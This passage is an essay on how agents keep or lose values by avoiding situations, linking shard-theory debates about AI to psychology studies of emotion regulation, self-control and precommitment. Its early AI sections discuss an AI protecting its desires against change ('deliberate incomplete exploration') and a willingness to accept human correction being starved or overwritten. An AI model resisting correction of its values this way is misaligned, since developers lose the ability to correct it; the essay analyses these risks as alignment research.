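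The woman has less reason to compromise, because she can easily avoid the candy store. Suppose again that she considers a bag of candy ten times as bad as the longer walk. If she works five days a week, five detours are as bad as half a bag of candy. A deal that allowed her one bag every Friday would be twice as bad as avoiding the store. If the detour were three times as long, five detours would be as bad as a bag and a half, and the deal would be better. She would still have to walk past the store on the other four days without buying anything, and people often try to solve this problem by committing themselves in advance.

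In December 2022, Lawrence Chan (posting as LawrenceC) set out the argument about avoided situations in a summary of shard theory. Chan agreed that an agent's overall behaviour should become more like a planner's as the agent becomes more coherent, but left open whether some values would take control from the others or all of them would merge.

Whether a threatened value can resist or bargain depends partly on how values combine into a decision, which shard theory doesn't specify. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* compared vetoes with weighted votes. If every value can veto any plan, and the values are intelligent enough to bargain, a plan succeeds only if it leaves every value at least as well served as before. If values have weighted votes, a group of similar values can take complete control. For example, if the robot's four diamond values together have 55% of the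 votes and usually agree, they win every decision on which they agree, whatever the other values favour. A veto would protect a minority value much better than a vote, but only when that value was active. Even with a veto, a pull towards candy would not affect a route that the woman chose without thinking about candy.

The AI researcher Nate Soares doubted that anyone could predict what the robot would care about after reflecting on its values. He thought the result would be very sensitive to how the robot resolved its internal conflicts, as it can be for humans. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring more about people who are out of sight, or by caring less about those nearby. Soares saw nothing in Turner's story that would settle such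 questions in favour of diamonds. He also didn't think that the strongest feeling would necessarily win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection.

This objection applies to confident predictions of starvation as well as merger, since an agent that reflects on a context-triggered value might extend it to new situations instead of avoiding its triggers. Turner replied that if the robot mostly bases its decisions on how many diamonds will result, it will reject any set of goals that leads to fewer. He also distinguished two kinds of conflict. Values for making diamonds and making staples compete for materials and energy, but the robot can divide these between them, perhaps by using one comet for diamonds and another for staples. A value for mocking people and a value for kindness favour opposite outcomes, so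 there is much less to trade, and the one with less influence on reflection may disappear.

Candy and health are somewhere in between. The woman's concern for her health gives her a reason to avoid the sugar but not the taste, so sugar-free candy might serve both values. But she would have to consider the taste while planning. Another participant in the debate with Soares distinguished feeling an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it from believing that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. In this view, the values most closely involved in reflection would shape the agent's final goals, and the agent would plan around the urge. The woman seems more likely to plan around her pull towards candy than to make it part of her final goals. Her concern for her health and her love for a friend could more plausibly merge, because both are probably active when she thinks about how to live.

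*Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), which Thomas Kwa wrote after brainstorming with David Udell, lists conditions that a plan for building a safe AI would have to meet. One of Udell's conditions is that making the AI much more intelligent doesn't lead to a few values eliminating the others and taking complete control. Kwa described several ways a value could lose influence, using the example of a willingness to let people correct the AI. If certain observations trigger this willingness and they no longer occur in the AI's new circumstances, the willingness stops affecting what the AI does. That would be accidental starvation, because no other value keeps the AI away from the trigger. The willingness might also do nothing to prevent changes to its own goals, so that training overwrites them. Or training might keep it simple while other values became more intelligent and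 gradually took over its influence.

Kwa also doubted that competition and negotiation between values could fully explain how people come to care about things. Kwa came to care about animal suffering partly because the surrounding culture respected such concern, and partly by reasoning from a concern for people. Kwa then went vegan for a month to get a clearer moral view, and decided that Kwa's moral intuitions were better without the association between animals and food. The month resembles starving a value, since it removed the usual triggers for thinking of animals as food. But Kwa did it to find out which intuitions to trust, and made a judgement at the end. An account of one value outcompeting another leaves this out.

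A value may be able to resist even very gradual change if it is sophisticated enough to shape the agent's plans. Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) includes a dialogue about this between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants to fill the world with pleasure but also wants to respect people's norms. It might never break a norm, yet slowly and unintentionally shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist replies that this assumes the AI respects norms in a stupid, short-sighted way. An AI that cared about norms could notice that its own behaviour was shifting them and count this against the plan. The pessimist answers that the shift needn't be deliberate, since human culture drifts with hardly any forethought. The optimist thinks a single AI would have more foresight than a whole culture.

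Byrnes concluded that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that the problem could well occur in practice if the two motives were out of balance. The optimist's reply also shows that a value can resist only if it is active while the agent plans and the agent looks far enough ahead to see the cumulative effect of many small steps. Alice's atheism failed the first condition and perhaps the second, and the pull towards candy fails both.

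### Staying away from cocaine

People often keep the values they have by avoiding situations that would strengthen competing ones. In a comment on LawrenceC's summary, Byrnes asked why he himself didn't want to take cocaine. He knew he would get addicted if he took it, and he didn't want that, so he had deliberately avoided it all his life. Because he had never taken the drug, he had no craving that could oppose this decision. If he had tried to avoid it only after becoming addicted, he would have had to plan against a value that was active much of the time.

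Byrnes was responding to the view that an AI trained by reinforcement will tend to come to pursue reward for its own sake. He suggested raising a young AI where it can't get direct control of its own reward. By the time its developers let it out, it might understand itself well enough to avoid situations that would get it addicted to reward, as he had avoided cocaine. He and LawrenceC ended up fairly close, with Byrnes arguing that this could work and LawrenceC that it could fail.

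In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes called this behaviour "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gave his avoidance of cigarettes as an everyday example. An AI that does this avoids certain situations because they would change its desires in ways it doesn't want. This is always good from the AI's point of view. For its developers, it is good if they like the desires the AI is protecting, and bad if they were hoping to correct them.

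Byrnes expected a capable AI to protect its desires by default, particularly desires about the distant future. For example, a man who is years into a project to prevent nuclear war, and making steady progress, would refuse a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He wants the project to succeed, and the workshop would destroy his motivation. But agents don't always resist such changes. Radical teenagers may dread becoming conservative, yet people are often happy with how their desires have changed over the decades. An agent's other desires can also lead it to accept a change or even seek one out. Turner gave the example of anger management, which people attend to change how they react. He thought an AI that cared about people could likewise seek out situations that rewarded it for helping them, to strengthen that concern.

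If an AI protects its early desires, the order of its experiences matters a lot, because it locks in the desires it acquires first. According to Byrnes, which desires come first may depend on quirks of the training environment or even on the random numbers used to start training.

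## Experiments on people who choose their situations

Byrnes's lifelong avoidance of cocaine is a single self-report, but psychologists have studied similar choices in thousands of people, who planned a pleasant weekend, kept their phones out of reach while studying, or tried to eat less meat. They first studied emotions and later competing desires. There is fairly good evidence that people can change how they feel by choosing their situations, and more mixed evidence that they can change what they do. There is much less evidence about what happens to a desire that people avoid, because researchers seldom went back to test it.

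### Five points at which to change an emotion

In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) treated emotions as response tendencies, which are short-lived changes in feeling, body and behaviour that a situation triggers. These tendencies push people towards an action but don't determine what they do, so a frightened man may whistle instead of running away. Gross identified five points at which people can influence an emotion as it develops.

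Suppose a man's sister invites him to dinner with a cousin who always makes him angry. The table lists the five points in order, with something he could do at each.

| Point | What the man could do |
|---|---|
| Situation selection | Decline the invitation |
| Situation modification | Go, but sit at the far end of the table |
| Attentional deployment | Concentrate on the food while the cousin talks |
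| Cognitive change | Tell himself that the cousin is nervous, not hostile |
| Response modulation | Get angry, but keep his voice level |

If he declines, nothing triggers his anger that evening, and if he declines every time, the anger weakens from disuse. If he goes and keeps his voice level, he feels the anger but doesn't act on it.

Declining should also take less effort. He only has to do it once, and he can do it days beforehand, while he is calm. At the table he would have to control himself for as long as the cousin kept talking, and people don't always have the mental resources for that. He could try to think of the cousin more kindly, which psychologists call reappraisal, but that also works less well when an emotion is very intense.

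He saves effort but misses an evening with his sister. Gross did not assume that regulating an emotion is good for a person, and noted that psychoanalysts had long ago described people who avoided so many sources of anxiety that their lives became very restricted.

People also choose situations to strengthen an emotion. In experiments by the psychologist Maya Tamir and colleagues, participants who expected to play a confrontational video game preferred music they thought would make them angry to exciting or neutral music. Those who expected a game about avoiding predators preferred activities likely to frighten them. A planning value can therefore strengthen a context-triggered one when the person expects the result to be useful. The woman who avoids the candy store might deliberately walk past a gym if seeing it made her want to exercise.

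### Planning a pleasant weekend

If acting early takes less effort, it should be most useful to people who find it hard to control their emotions later. *Situation Selection is a Particularly Effective Emotion Regulation Strategy* (Webb, Lindquist and colleagues, 2017) tested this in people who react strongly to events and people who think they are bad at controlling their feelings, two groups that overlap a good deal.

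Their first study was an online survey of 301 adults. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as whether they avoided people who put them in a bad mood. They also answered questions about their emotional reactions, how well they could control them, and how happy, anxious or depressed they were. Across the whole sample, people who chose their situations more reported only slightly better well-being. The correlations were all 0.20 or smaller, with almost none for anxiety.

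The pattern was clearer among people with strong reactions, whom the researchers represented by a score one standard deviation above average. Among them, a similar increase in situation selection went with 2.2 more points on a life-satisfaction scale that runs from 5 to 35, and with less depression and anxiety. Among people with weak reactions, situation selection was not reliably linked to any of these. But a survey can't show what caused what, and people with happier lives may have more pleasant situations to choose from.

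The second study was an experiment with 125 people, who filled in a questionnaire on a Friday. The researchers randomly chose some of them to make a plan: when deciding what to do that weekend, they would select activities that would make them feel good and avoid things that would make them feel bad. These people repeated the plan to themselves three times. The others made no plan. On Monday, everyone divided each day of the weekend into up to ten episodes and rated how they had felt in each episode on a nine-point scale from sad to happy.

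The planners averaged 6.67 and the others 6.17, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This is a fairly large effect for one sentence repeated three times. The planners also reported choosing their situations more, averaging 4.14 on a five-point scale compared with 3.71 for the others.

The plan clearly helped people who thought they were bad at controlling their emotions (a regression coefficient of 0.36) and had no reliable effect on those who thought they were good at it (0.08). The coefficient was 0.33 for people with strong reactions and 0.10 for those with weak ones, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). The two traits were so strongly correlated in this sample (−0.76) that the results don't show which of them matters.

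Two weaknesses in the experiment make the half-point benefit hard to interpret. The control group had no plan, so part of the benefit may have come from having any plan at all. And people who promised a researcher on Friday to do things that make them feel good may be inclined to report on Monday that they felt good. Webb and colleagues found the same result after allowing for participants' tendency to deceive themselves, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

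The instruction also combined approaching pleasant situations with avoiding unpleasant ones, and only avoidance could weaken an emotion by depriving it of occasions to arise. Someone who spent Saturday at the beach may have felt better because of the beach, regardless of what she avoided. At most, the Monday ratings suggest that participants expressed unpleasant emotions less that weekend. Webb and colleagues measured feelings but never put participants back into the situations they had avoided. If the angry man had taken part and skipped his sister's dinner, they would have recorded his pleasant Saturday but not how he reacted when he next met his cousin.

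### From emotions to temptations

In 2016, Angela Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and Gross applied the same five points to self-control. In their process model, an impulse develops in a cycle. A person enters a situation, notices something in it, judges how good it would be, and responds. The response changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. *Working from home during the COVID‐19 crisis* illustrates this with an employee working at the dining table who notices the sofa, decides that rest is important and lies down. Once the employee is on the sofa, the impulse to stay there is stronger than the impulse to lie down was.

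Situation selection comes before all of this. *MindHike, a Digital Coaching Application to Promote Self-Control* describes it as choosing situations that favour the parts of a person's valuation that serve goals over the parts that serve temptations. This description is close to the argument about the woman and the candy store, but it concerns which desire a person acts on at the time, not what happens to the other desire afterwards.

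If impulses grow with each turn of the cycle, strategies that act early should work better than those that act late. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* gives the example of a man who is trying to quit smoking and whose friends are going to a pub where people smoke. According to the model, he will do better by meeting his friends somewhere else than by going to the pub and resisting the urge to smoke.

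The best-known support for this prediction comes from a 2016 study in which Duckworth and another group of colleagues told some students to remove temptations from their surroundings, told others to use willpower, and gave a control group neither instruction. Each group had about 50 students. The students told to remove temptations reported more success with their academic goals than either of the other groups.

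The result depends on what the comparison group did, and telling students to use willpower may have given them little to do. *Whither Inhibition?* argues that inhibiting an impulse is a goal and that researchers should study how people reach it. Telling a student to "resist your phone" gives her a goal without a way to reach it, while "put your phone in another room" gives her something she can do at once. The experiment may therefore show that concrete instructions work better than vague ones, whether or not they tell students to act early.

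Later studies of students were larger but not experimental. Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022), in *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, asked 5,563 American high school students how they got themselves to study for the SAT, a college admission exam. Those who used strategies spent more hours practising and scored higher than those who relied on willpower, even after the researchers allowed for earlier scores on a preliminary version of the exam. Students who used more strategies scored higher, though the difference shrank with each additional strategy, and extra practice time seemed to account for the whole benefit. A second survey of 14,259 students, with the analysis registered in advance, confirmed these results.

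This compares willpower with strategies in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing or changing a situation. A simpler finding comes closer. Character Lab's *hack your space* reports that among thousands of high school students, those who kept their phones farther away while studying had higher grades. It warns that correlation is not causation. For example, a student who finds chemistry fascinating may get good grades because of that interest, and may also not care where her phone is.

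All three student studies measured progress: goals met, hours practised, exam scores or grades. Progress is indirect evidence about expression, since a student who practises for longer has probably spent less time on her phone. It doesn't measure the phone's stored pull, and nobody tested that by putting the phones back on the students' desks at the end of term and counting how often they picked them up.

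### Nine weeks of eating less meat

In *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, a trial published in September 2026, Seffen, König and Dohle compared situational strategies with a stronger alternative than willpower alone and also examined habits. They studied 156 students in Germany who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less. For the first week, the students ate as usual and recorded their meat consumption in a diary every evening. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups, all of which tried to cut down for the next three weeks.

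One group received a daily tip about choosing situations, such as going to restaurants with appealing vegetarian dishes. Another received tips for the moment of temptation, such as focusing on the vegetarian options or thinking about the harm eating meat does. A third received the two kinds on alternate days, and the fourth received only a reminder to fill in the diary. A month after the tips stopped, the students kept the diary for one more week.

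They ate less meat whichever tips they got. The share of their main meals without meat rose from 59% at the start to 72% during the three weeks. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how much less meat each group ate per main meal. The starting average was about 46 grams.

| Tips received | Reduction during the three weeks | Reduction a month later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 g | 20.2 g |
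| For the moment of temptation | 14.3 g | 14.5 g |
| About situations | 18.7 g | 21.1 g |
| Both kinds | 20.8 g | 24.2 g |

The group with situational tips cut their meat consumption by 4.4 grams more than the group with tips for the moment of temptation, but the plausible range for this difference ran from 13 grams more to 4 grams less. The students who received no tips did about as well as the rest. Seffen and colleagues suggested that much of the reduction came from keeping a diary, which made everyone notice what they ate. Tips did slightly reduce the chance that a meal contained any meat during the three weeks, and a mixture of both kinds helped more than either kind alone.

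These are measures of expression, and situational strategies had no clear advantage on them. The researchers also came closer to measuring stored strength than anyone else discussed here. They asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about eating meat, such as that they did it automatically. The average rating was the measure of habit strength, and it fell in all the groups. A month after the tips ended, it had fallen about one point more in the group given situational tips than in the group given tips for the moment of temptation.

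We would expect this result if avoiding tempting situations weakened the habit itself, but there are other explanations. The situational group began with a stronger habit, averaging 4.39 against 3.94, so it had further to fall, and unusually high scores tend to drop when researchers measure them again. The comparison was also one of many exploratory comparisons that the researchers made on secondary outcomes. A student who has spent three weeks planning where to eat may also call her meals less automatic because she now thinks about them, even if the smell of a sausage attracts her as much as before.

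Two earlier studies reviewed by Seffen and colleagues give some reason to suspect that the attraction survives. Young adults who took a month-long pledge or challenge ate less meat while it lasted, but the effect had faded a month later in one study and three months later in the other. Expression of the desire dropped and then recovered, as it would for the student who spends a month in the library and then visits a friend with a games console. However, these people gave up only eating meat and may still have smelled it or sat beside others who ate it, so their month was closer to overruling a desire than to avoiding the situations that prompt it.

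Other comparisons of early and late strategies have also given mixed results. Seffen and colleagues cite studies of schoolwork, spending and food that favoured early, situational strategies, and a review of studies on saving money in which early and late strategies worked about equally well. In a recent experiment on healthy eating, one group learned to change its physical surroundings and another learned to think about the consequences of unhealthy food. Both kinds of training helped somewhat with things like cravings, but neither consistently changed what people ate, and acting earlier brought no advantage.

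### Desires that arise in daily life

In trials, researchers tell people what to do. To find out what people do on their own, researchers use experience sampling, in which people respond to phone prompts at random times by reporting what they are feeling or doing. *Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021) used this method with 197 people, mostly students, who received seven prompts a day for a week. Each time, they reported whether they had felt a desire in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether they could have satisfied it, whether they tried to resist, how they resisted and whether they gave in.

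They reported 4,462 desires. When they could satisfy a desire and didn't try to resist, they gave in 94% of the time. When they tried to resist at least a little, they gave in 58% of the time. The table covers the desires they tried to resist. Its last column shows how much each strategy multiplied the odds of holding out, compared with not using it.

| Strategy | How often people used it | Effect on the odds of holding out |
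|---|---|---|
| Leaving the situation | 10% | × 2.28 |
| Willpower | 21% | × 2.28 |
| Remembering why the desire was bad | 17% | × 2.11 |
| Remembering a goal | 29% | × 1.58 |
| Distraction | 20% | × 1.42 |
| Promising to give in later | 27% | × 1.38 |

If someone would otherwise hold out one time in three, multiplying the odds by 2.28 raises this to slightly more than half the time. Leaving the situation had the same effect as using willpower, which contradicts the prediction that earlier strategies work better. People who combined strategies did better still.

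Willpower may have appeared equally effective partly because of how people explain their own success. Someone who has just refused a biscuit may conclude that she used willpower, even if she was thinking about something else. Also, the people who left the situation changed it late, when they already felt the desire. Their choice resembles that of the woman walking out of the candy store, whereas the argument about avoided situations is about choosing another street.

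Milyavskaya and colleagues recorded something closer to that choice. People could not have satisfied about a third of their desires, and in 27% of these cases they said this was because they had arranged their surroundings to prevent it. That is about 9% of all desires, or some 390 in the week. For example, someone might have wanted chocolate in the evening after making sure there was none in the house.

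In these cases, situation selection stopped the behaviour but not the desire. The wish for chocolate was active, so it could still change through learning, unlike the student's urge to play while she worked at the library.

The cases that most resemble starvation are missing from the data. Someone who arranges her life so well that she never thinks of chocolate has no desire to report when her phone prompts her, so experience sampling underestimates situation selection most in the people who are best at it. Milyavskaya and colleagues pointed out that they had probably missed many successes of this kind.

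Larger collections of daily reports support the view that no single strategy is best. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* (Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 14,067 conflicts, which included starting and persisting with a dull task as well as resisting an impulse. Of 22 strategies, eight were associated with more success and three with less. Zach Williamson and Ben Wilkowski found in two studies of undergraduates that people who used any of five strategies, from avoiding temptations to resisting them, tended to make more progress towards their goals, though the two studies didn't fully agree about resisting. They thought timing might matter more than the choice of strategy. TherapyToronto's *Study suggests planning to avoid temptations helps in goal pursuit* reports their view that any of these strategies can be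 part of a plan made before the temptation arises.

### Do people with high self-control meet fewer temptations?

People with high self-control may be better at resisting temptation, or they may have less to resist. In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation* describes a study by the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, in which over 200 people reported their desires by smartphone for a week. Those with high self-control were happier and more satisfied with their lives, which would be surprising if they spent their days fighting temptation.

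The newest evidence also suggests that they have less to resist. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four sets of daily reports, 32,049 in all, from 559 people. They asked whether people with high self-control are better off because they resist well, because their desires and goals conflict less often, or because they choose to give in to desires that conflict with little else. They call the third possibility strategic indulgence. It is the opposite of starvation, because a woman who enjoys candy on days when it does her no harm keeps reinforcing a desire that a detour would leave unreinforced.

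In an earlier study reported by the British Psychological Society, students who faced fewer temptations during one week went on to make more progress towards their goals. How often they used willpower made no difference to their progress. More self-disciplined students faced fewer temptations, but the link between temptation and progress remained after the researchers allowed for self-discipline.

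The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared different goals of the same student. A student who often faced temptations that conflicted with one goal but not another was no more likely to succeed at the second. If avoiding temptations caused success, one would expect students to do best at the goals they had protected from temptation. Students with few temptations may instead differ from others in some general way, for example by having less stressful lives or a quieter place to live.

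Even if people with high self-control do meet fewer temptations, daily reports can't show whether they avoid tempting things or are less tempted by them. Suppose two men each report one desire for cake in a week. One takes a route to work with no bakery on it, and the other passes three bakeries a day and hardly notices them. Their reports would be identical, although the first man's stored desire might be as strong as anybody's. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by showing both men the same cake and asking how much they wanted it, but the daily studies recorded desires only as they arose.

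### Wrong forecasts

The woman on her way home from work can easily predict that the candy store will make her want candy, but the effects of other situations are harder to foresee. For example, Webb and colleagues note that people who seldom exercise tend to expect it to be unpleasant, yet often feel better when they do it.

A mistake like this can last because it keeps people out of the situations that would correct it. A man who believes that he would hate running never runs, so he never learns that he is wrong. Some people with social anxiety avoid company in the same way, and therapists often encourage them to enter the situations they fear and test their expectations.

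Skill at forecasting feelings may partly explain why some people choose their situations and others don't. Older adults are more selective about their company than younger adults, perhaps because they are better at predicting how an evening with someone will make them feel. In another study that Webb and colleagues cite, older people avoided negative videos and articles even when asked only to look at whatever interested them, but younger people did so only when they were trying to feel better. Webb and colleagues suggest that people with strong reactions might also be good forecasters, which would help explain why the weekend plan worked best for them, but nobody had tested this.

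People also have to forecast far enough ahead. The weekend plan was to choose what would make them feel good, but it didn't specify when, so someone could follow it by skipping the gym on Saturday. People in a bad mood are especially likely to look for something that will cheer them up immediately. Situation selection can therefore satisfy a short-term desire as well as further a long-term plan. If a wish for comfort keeps the man on the sofa, any liking he has for exercise may weaken because he doesn't exercise.

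### Situations that people can't choose

The woman can avoid the candy store by taking another street, but many triggers can't be avoided this way. The most common desire in Milyavskaya and colleagues' study was for sleep, with 535 reports, and its trigger is often just being tired. The next most common was for food, and a person who keeps biscuits out of the house will still get hungry.

Other people also limit which situations someone can choose. Seffen and colleagues cite research in Britain and Germany showing that people trying to eat less meat have most trouble when they eat out or with others, on Sundays, at barbecues and on special occasions. People attend these events for the company, which they miss if they stay away. In an earlier study by Seffen and two colleagues, participants rated trying to change their social surroundings as one of the less promising strategies.

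An avoidance plan also has to last, but the weekend experiment ran for only three days, and Milyavskaya and colleagues followed daily desires for a week. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Self-Control Strategies Involve Much More Than Willpower, Research Shows* reports a caution from the economist George Loewenstein that many studies of self-control were small and brief, so nobody knew how long the benefits would last. A student who keeps her phone in another room throughout a three-year degree has to make that decision hundreds of times, sometimes on evenings when she is tired and already thinking about her phone. She could reduce the number of decisions by making one in advance that is hard to reverse.

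## Precommitment in people

Precommitment means restricting or penalising one's own later options before a temptation arrives. In the classic example, from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he longs to go to the Sirens and signals to his men to untie him, but they tie him tighter and row on.

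Ulysses and his crew all get past the Sirens safely, for different reasons. Ulysses hears the song and wants to go to them, but the ropes stop him. His men never hear the song, so they never want to go. The student who works at the library is like the crew, because she doesn't see her games console and feels no urge to play. If she stayed in her living room and lent the console's power cable to a neighbour, she would be like Ulysses, because she would feel the urge but couldn't act on it.

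Values change mostly while they are active, so the crew, who never hear the song, should be just as vulnerable to the Sirens after the voyage as before. Ulysses's desire could weaken because it goes unsatisfied, or strengthen because he enjoys the song.

Most precommitment, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, prevents or penalizes giving in but leaves the triggers in place. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the desire has weakened. Researchers have to check again after the commitment ends to find out whether it has.

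### Why plans change

The economist Robert Strotz began the modern theory of precommitment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether people who make the best plan they can for the future will still want to follow it when the time comes. In general they will not, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

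Suppose candy gives the woman on her way home 6 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm later. She gives any later pleasure or harm half the weight of an immediate one.

| | Pleasure | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| At the counter | 6 | 5 | +1 |

At her desk, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she plans not to buy any candy. At the counter, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so she buys some. Economists call this a preference reversal. If each minute of delay always reduced value by the same proportion, the extra delay at her desk would reduce the pleasure and the harm by the same proportion, and she would make the same choice in both places.

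According to Strotz, someone who doesn't foresee such reversals will keep making plans and abandoning them. Someone who does foresee them can either precommit or make only plans he will later be willing to carry out. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, explain precommitment using a decision system with several discount rates. In an extreme version that produces the numbers in the table, one part of the woman's decision system ignores delay, the other counts only what is immediate, and she acts on the average. At her desk, the patient part rates candy at 6 − 10 = −4 and the impatient part rates it at 0, which averages −2. At the counter, the ratings are −4 and +6, which average +1. At her desk, the impatient part has no effect on her decision, so nothing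 opposes a plan to take another street.

Precommitment takes very little sophistication. In 1974, the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave ten pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most pecked the key more than 95% of the time. Ainslie then added another key, which they could peck earlier to prevent the first key from becoming available. Three of the ten consistently pecked the new key, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect.

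In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling described people as behaving like two selves, for instance one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco. The first self may be in charge most of the time, but the other needs only occasional control to ruin its plans. Schelling collected tactics for dealing with this conflict, such as putting the alarm clock across the room. Another came from a clinic in Denver, where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would send if a random test showed that they had used the drug.

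In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster tried to define what these tactics have in common. He described binding oneself as making one decision in order to make a later one more likely. The first decision has to change something in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. The first decision also has to meet less resistance than the later one would have met without it. The woman's choice of street satisfies this condition because candy tempts her much less at her desk than at the store.

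### Hot and cold states

In Strotz's theory, candy tempts the woman because she could have it immediately, whereas in the argument about avoided situations it tempts her because she is near the store and something there triggers her desire. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) presents a model of such triggers, the closest formal counterpart to that argument in research on people. Its premises are that addicts often take a drug by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand and manage this weakness.

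In the model, a person starts each period in a "cold" state, in which he can plan, and chooses a way of life. He can expose himself to cues (for example, by going to parties), avoid them (for example, by staying at home), or enter rehabilitation, which is costly but prevents him from using the drug during that period. Exposure is more enjoyable in itself, but it makes him more likely to enter a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug whether or not it is best for him. If he stays cold, he decides rationally whether to take it.

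His level of addiction rises when he uses the drug and falls when he doesn't, and a higher level makes the hot state more likely. Once he has used the drug, his level can become low again, but never as low as that of someone who has never tried it.

Suppose a smoker has three levels of addiction, each period is a week, and he smokes only when he is hot. A week of smoking raises him one level, up to the third, and a week without smoking lowers him one, down to the first. The percentages for each level in the table are made up, and the last two rows follow from them.

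| | Evenings in bars | Evenings at home |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of entering the hot state, level 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Level 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Level 3 | 60% | 15% |
| Weeks at level 1, in the long run | 60% | 94% |
| Weeks in which he smokes, in the long run | 32% | 5% |

Staying at home reduces the risk at each level to a quarter, but it reduces his smoking to a sixth because he also spends more time at the lowest level. If he went back to the bars after a long time at home, his weekly risk would probably start at 20%, but after a while he would again smoke in about 32% of weeks. In this example, avoiding bars has weakened his desire, but it stays weaker only as long as he keeps avoiding them or happens not to smoke there.

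The desire weakens in Bernheim and Rangel's model because they assume that the level of addiction falls in any period without use. It would fall just as much if a smoker spent every evening in a bar and never smoked, so the model treats restraint around cues (Ulysses's ropes) as being as effective as avoiding them (his crew's wax). The model also leaves out conflict between desires, since a person in the hot state always takes the drug. Bernheim and Rangel therefore show how a planner would manage a triggered desire that fades with disuse, but they don't show that it does fade.

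Later work relaxed the assumption that a trigger takes complete control. In *A foundation for cue triggered behavior*, a cue arouses a "hot self" and gives it more weight in the decision, but a "cold self" still has some influence. The model applies to many kinds of choice, including gifts to charity.

A trigger might make a person more impatient in general, or it might strengthen one desire without changing the others. Knauth, Mathar and colleagues (2023) tested the first possibility in *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting* by showing 38 men erotic and neutral pictures before they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The erotic pictures produced a stronger response in reward-related parts of the brain but did not make the men less patient. Earlier studies had given mixed results, and this one was small. If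 its finding holds, passing the candy store might strengthen the woman's wish for candy without making her careless about her savings.

### Precommitment against willpower

In *Restricting Temptations* (2013), Crockett, Braams and colleagues compared precommitment with willpower in the laboratory. Male volunteers chose between an erotic picture they could see at once and one they would enjoy more but had to wait for. When they had to rely on willpower, they could give in and choose the immediate picture at any time during the wait. When they could precommit, they could remove that option at the start.

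Volunteers chose the better, delayed picture more often when they could precommit, and the more impulsive ones benefited most. The weekend plan that Webb and colleagues tested similarly helped mainly people who thought they were bad at controlling their emotions. This makes sense, because people who seldom give in to temptation have little to gain from making it impossible to give in.

Compared with willpower, precommitment therefore worked better in the experiment than leaving a situation had in the daily reports, perhaps because the volunteers could remove the option before the wait began. But the experiment measured choices over short delays. The volunteers may have wanted the immediate picture just as much after giving it up, as Ulysses still wanted to go to the Sirens when he was tied to the mast.

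### Locked savings and a bet on smoking

The economists Ashraf, Karlan and Yin also tested precommitment, working with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, they designed a savings account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. The only difference was that customers couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen when they opened the account. Nearly half were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or the local fiesta. Most also bought a locked box for loose change that only the bank had the key to.

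The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former customers and randomly divided them into three groups. They offered the account to one group, encouraged another to save without offering it, and left the third alone. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account.

A year later, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than people left alone. That was about eight dollars, or 81% of what they had started with. The average includes everyone assigned to the offer, whether or not they opened an account. Encouragement alone had no reliable effect. The offer group was also 5.6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings, though the difference in pesos could have been due to chance.

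The survey had asked people to choose between money now and more money in a month, then between money in six months and more money in seven. Women who were impatient about the first choice and patient about the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. This fits Strotz's idea that people who foresee a reversal will want to prevent it, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Among men, the difference was under five points and not reliable.

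The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't turn up. Of the 781 people offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. By the end they had deposited about 550 pesos each on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

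Before hearing about the contract, 74% of those who later signed it had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who turned it down. Only about a third of the signers passed the test. People can evidently foresee a temptation well enough to bet that they will resist it, and still badly underestimate its strength.

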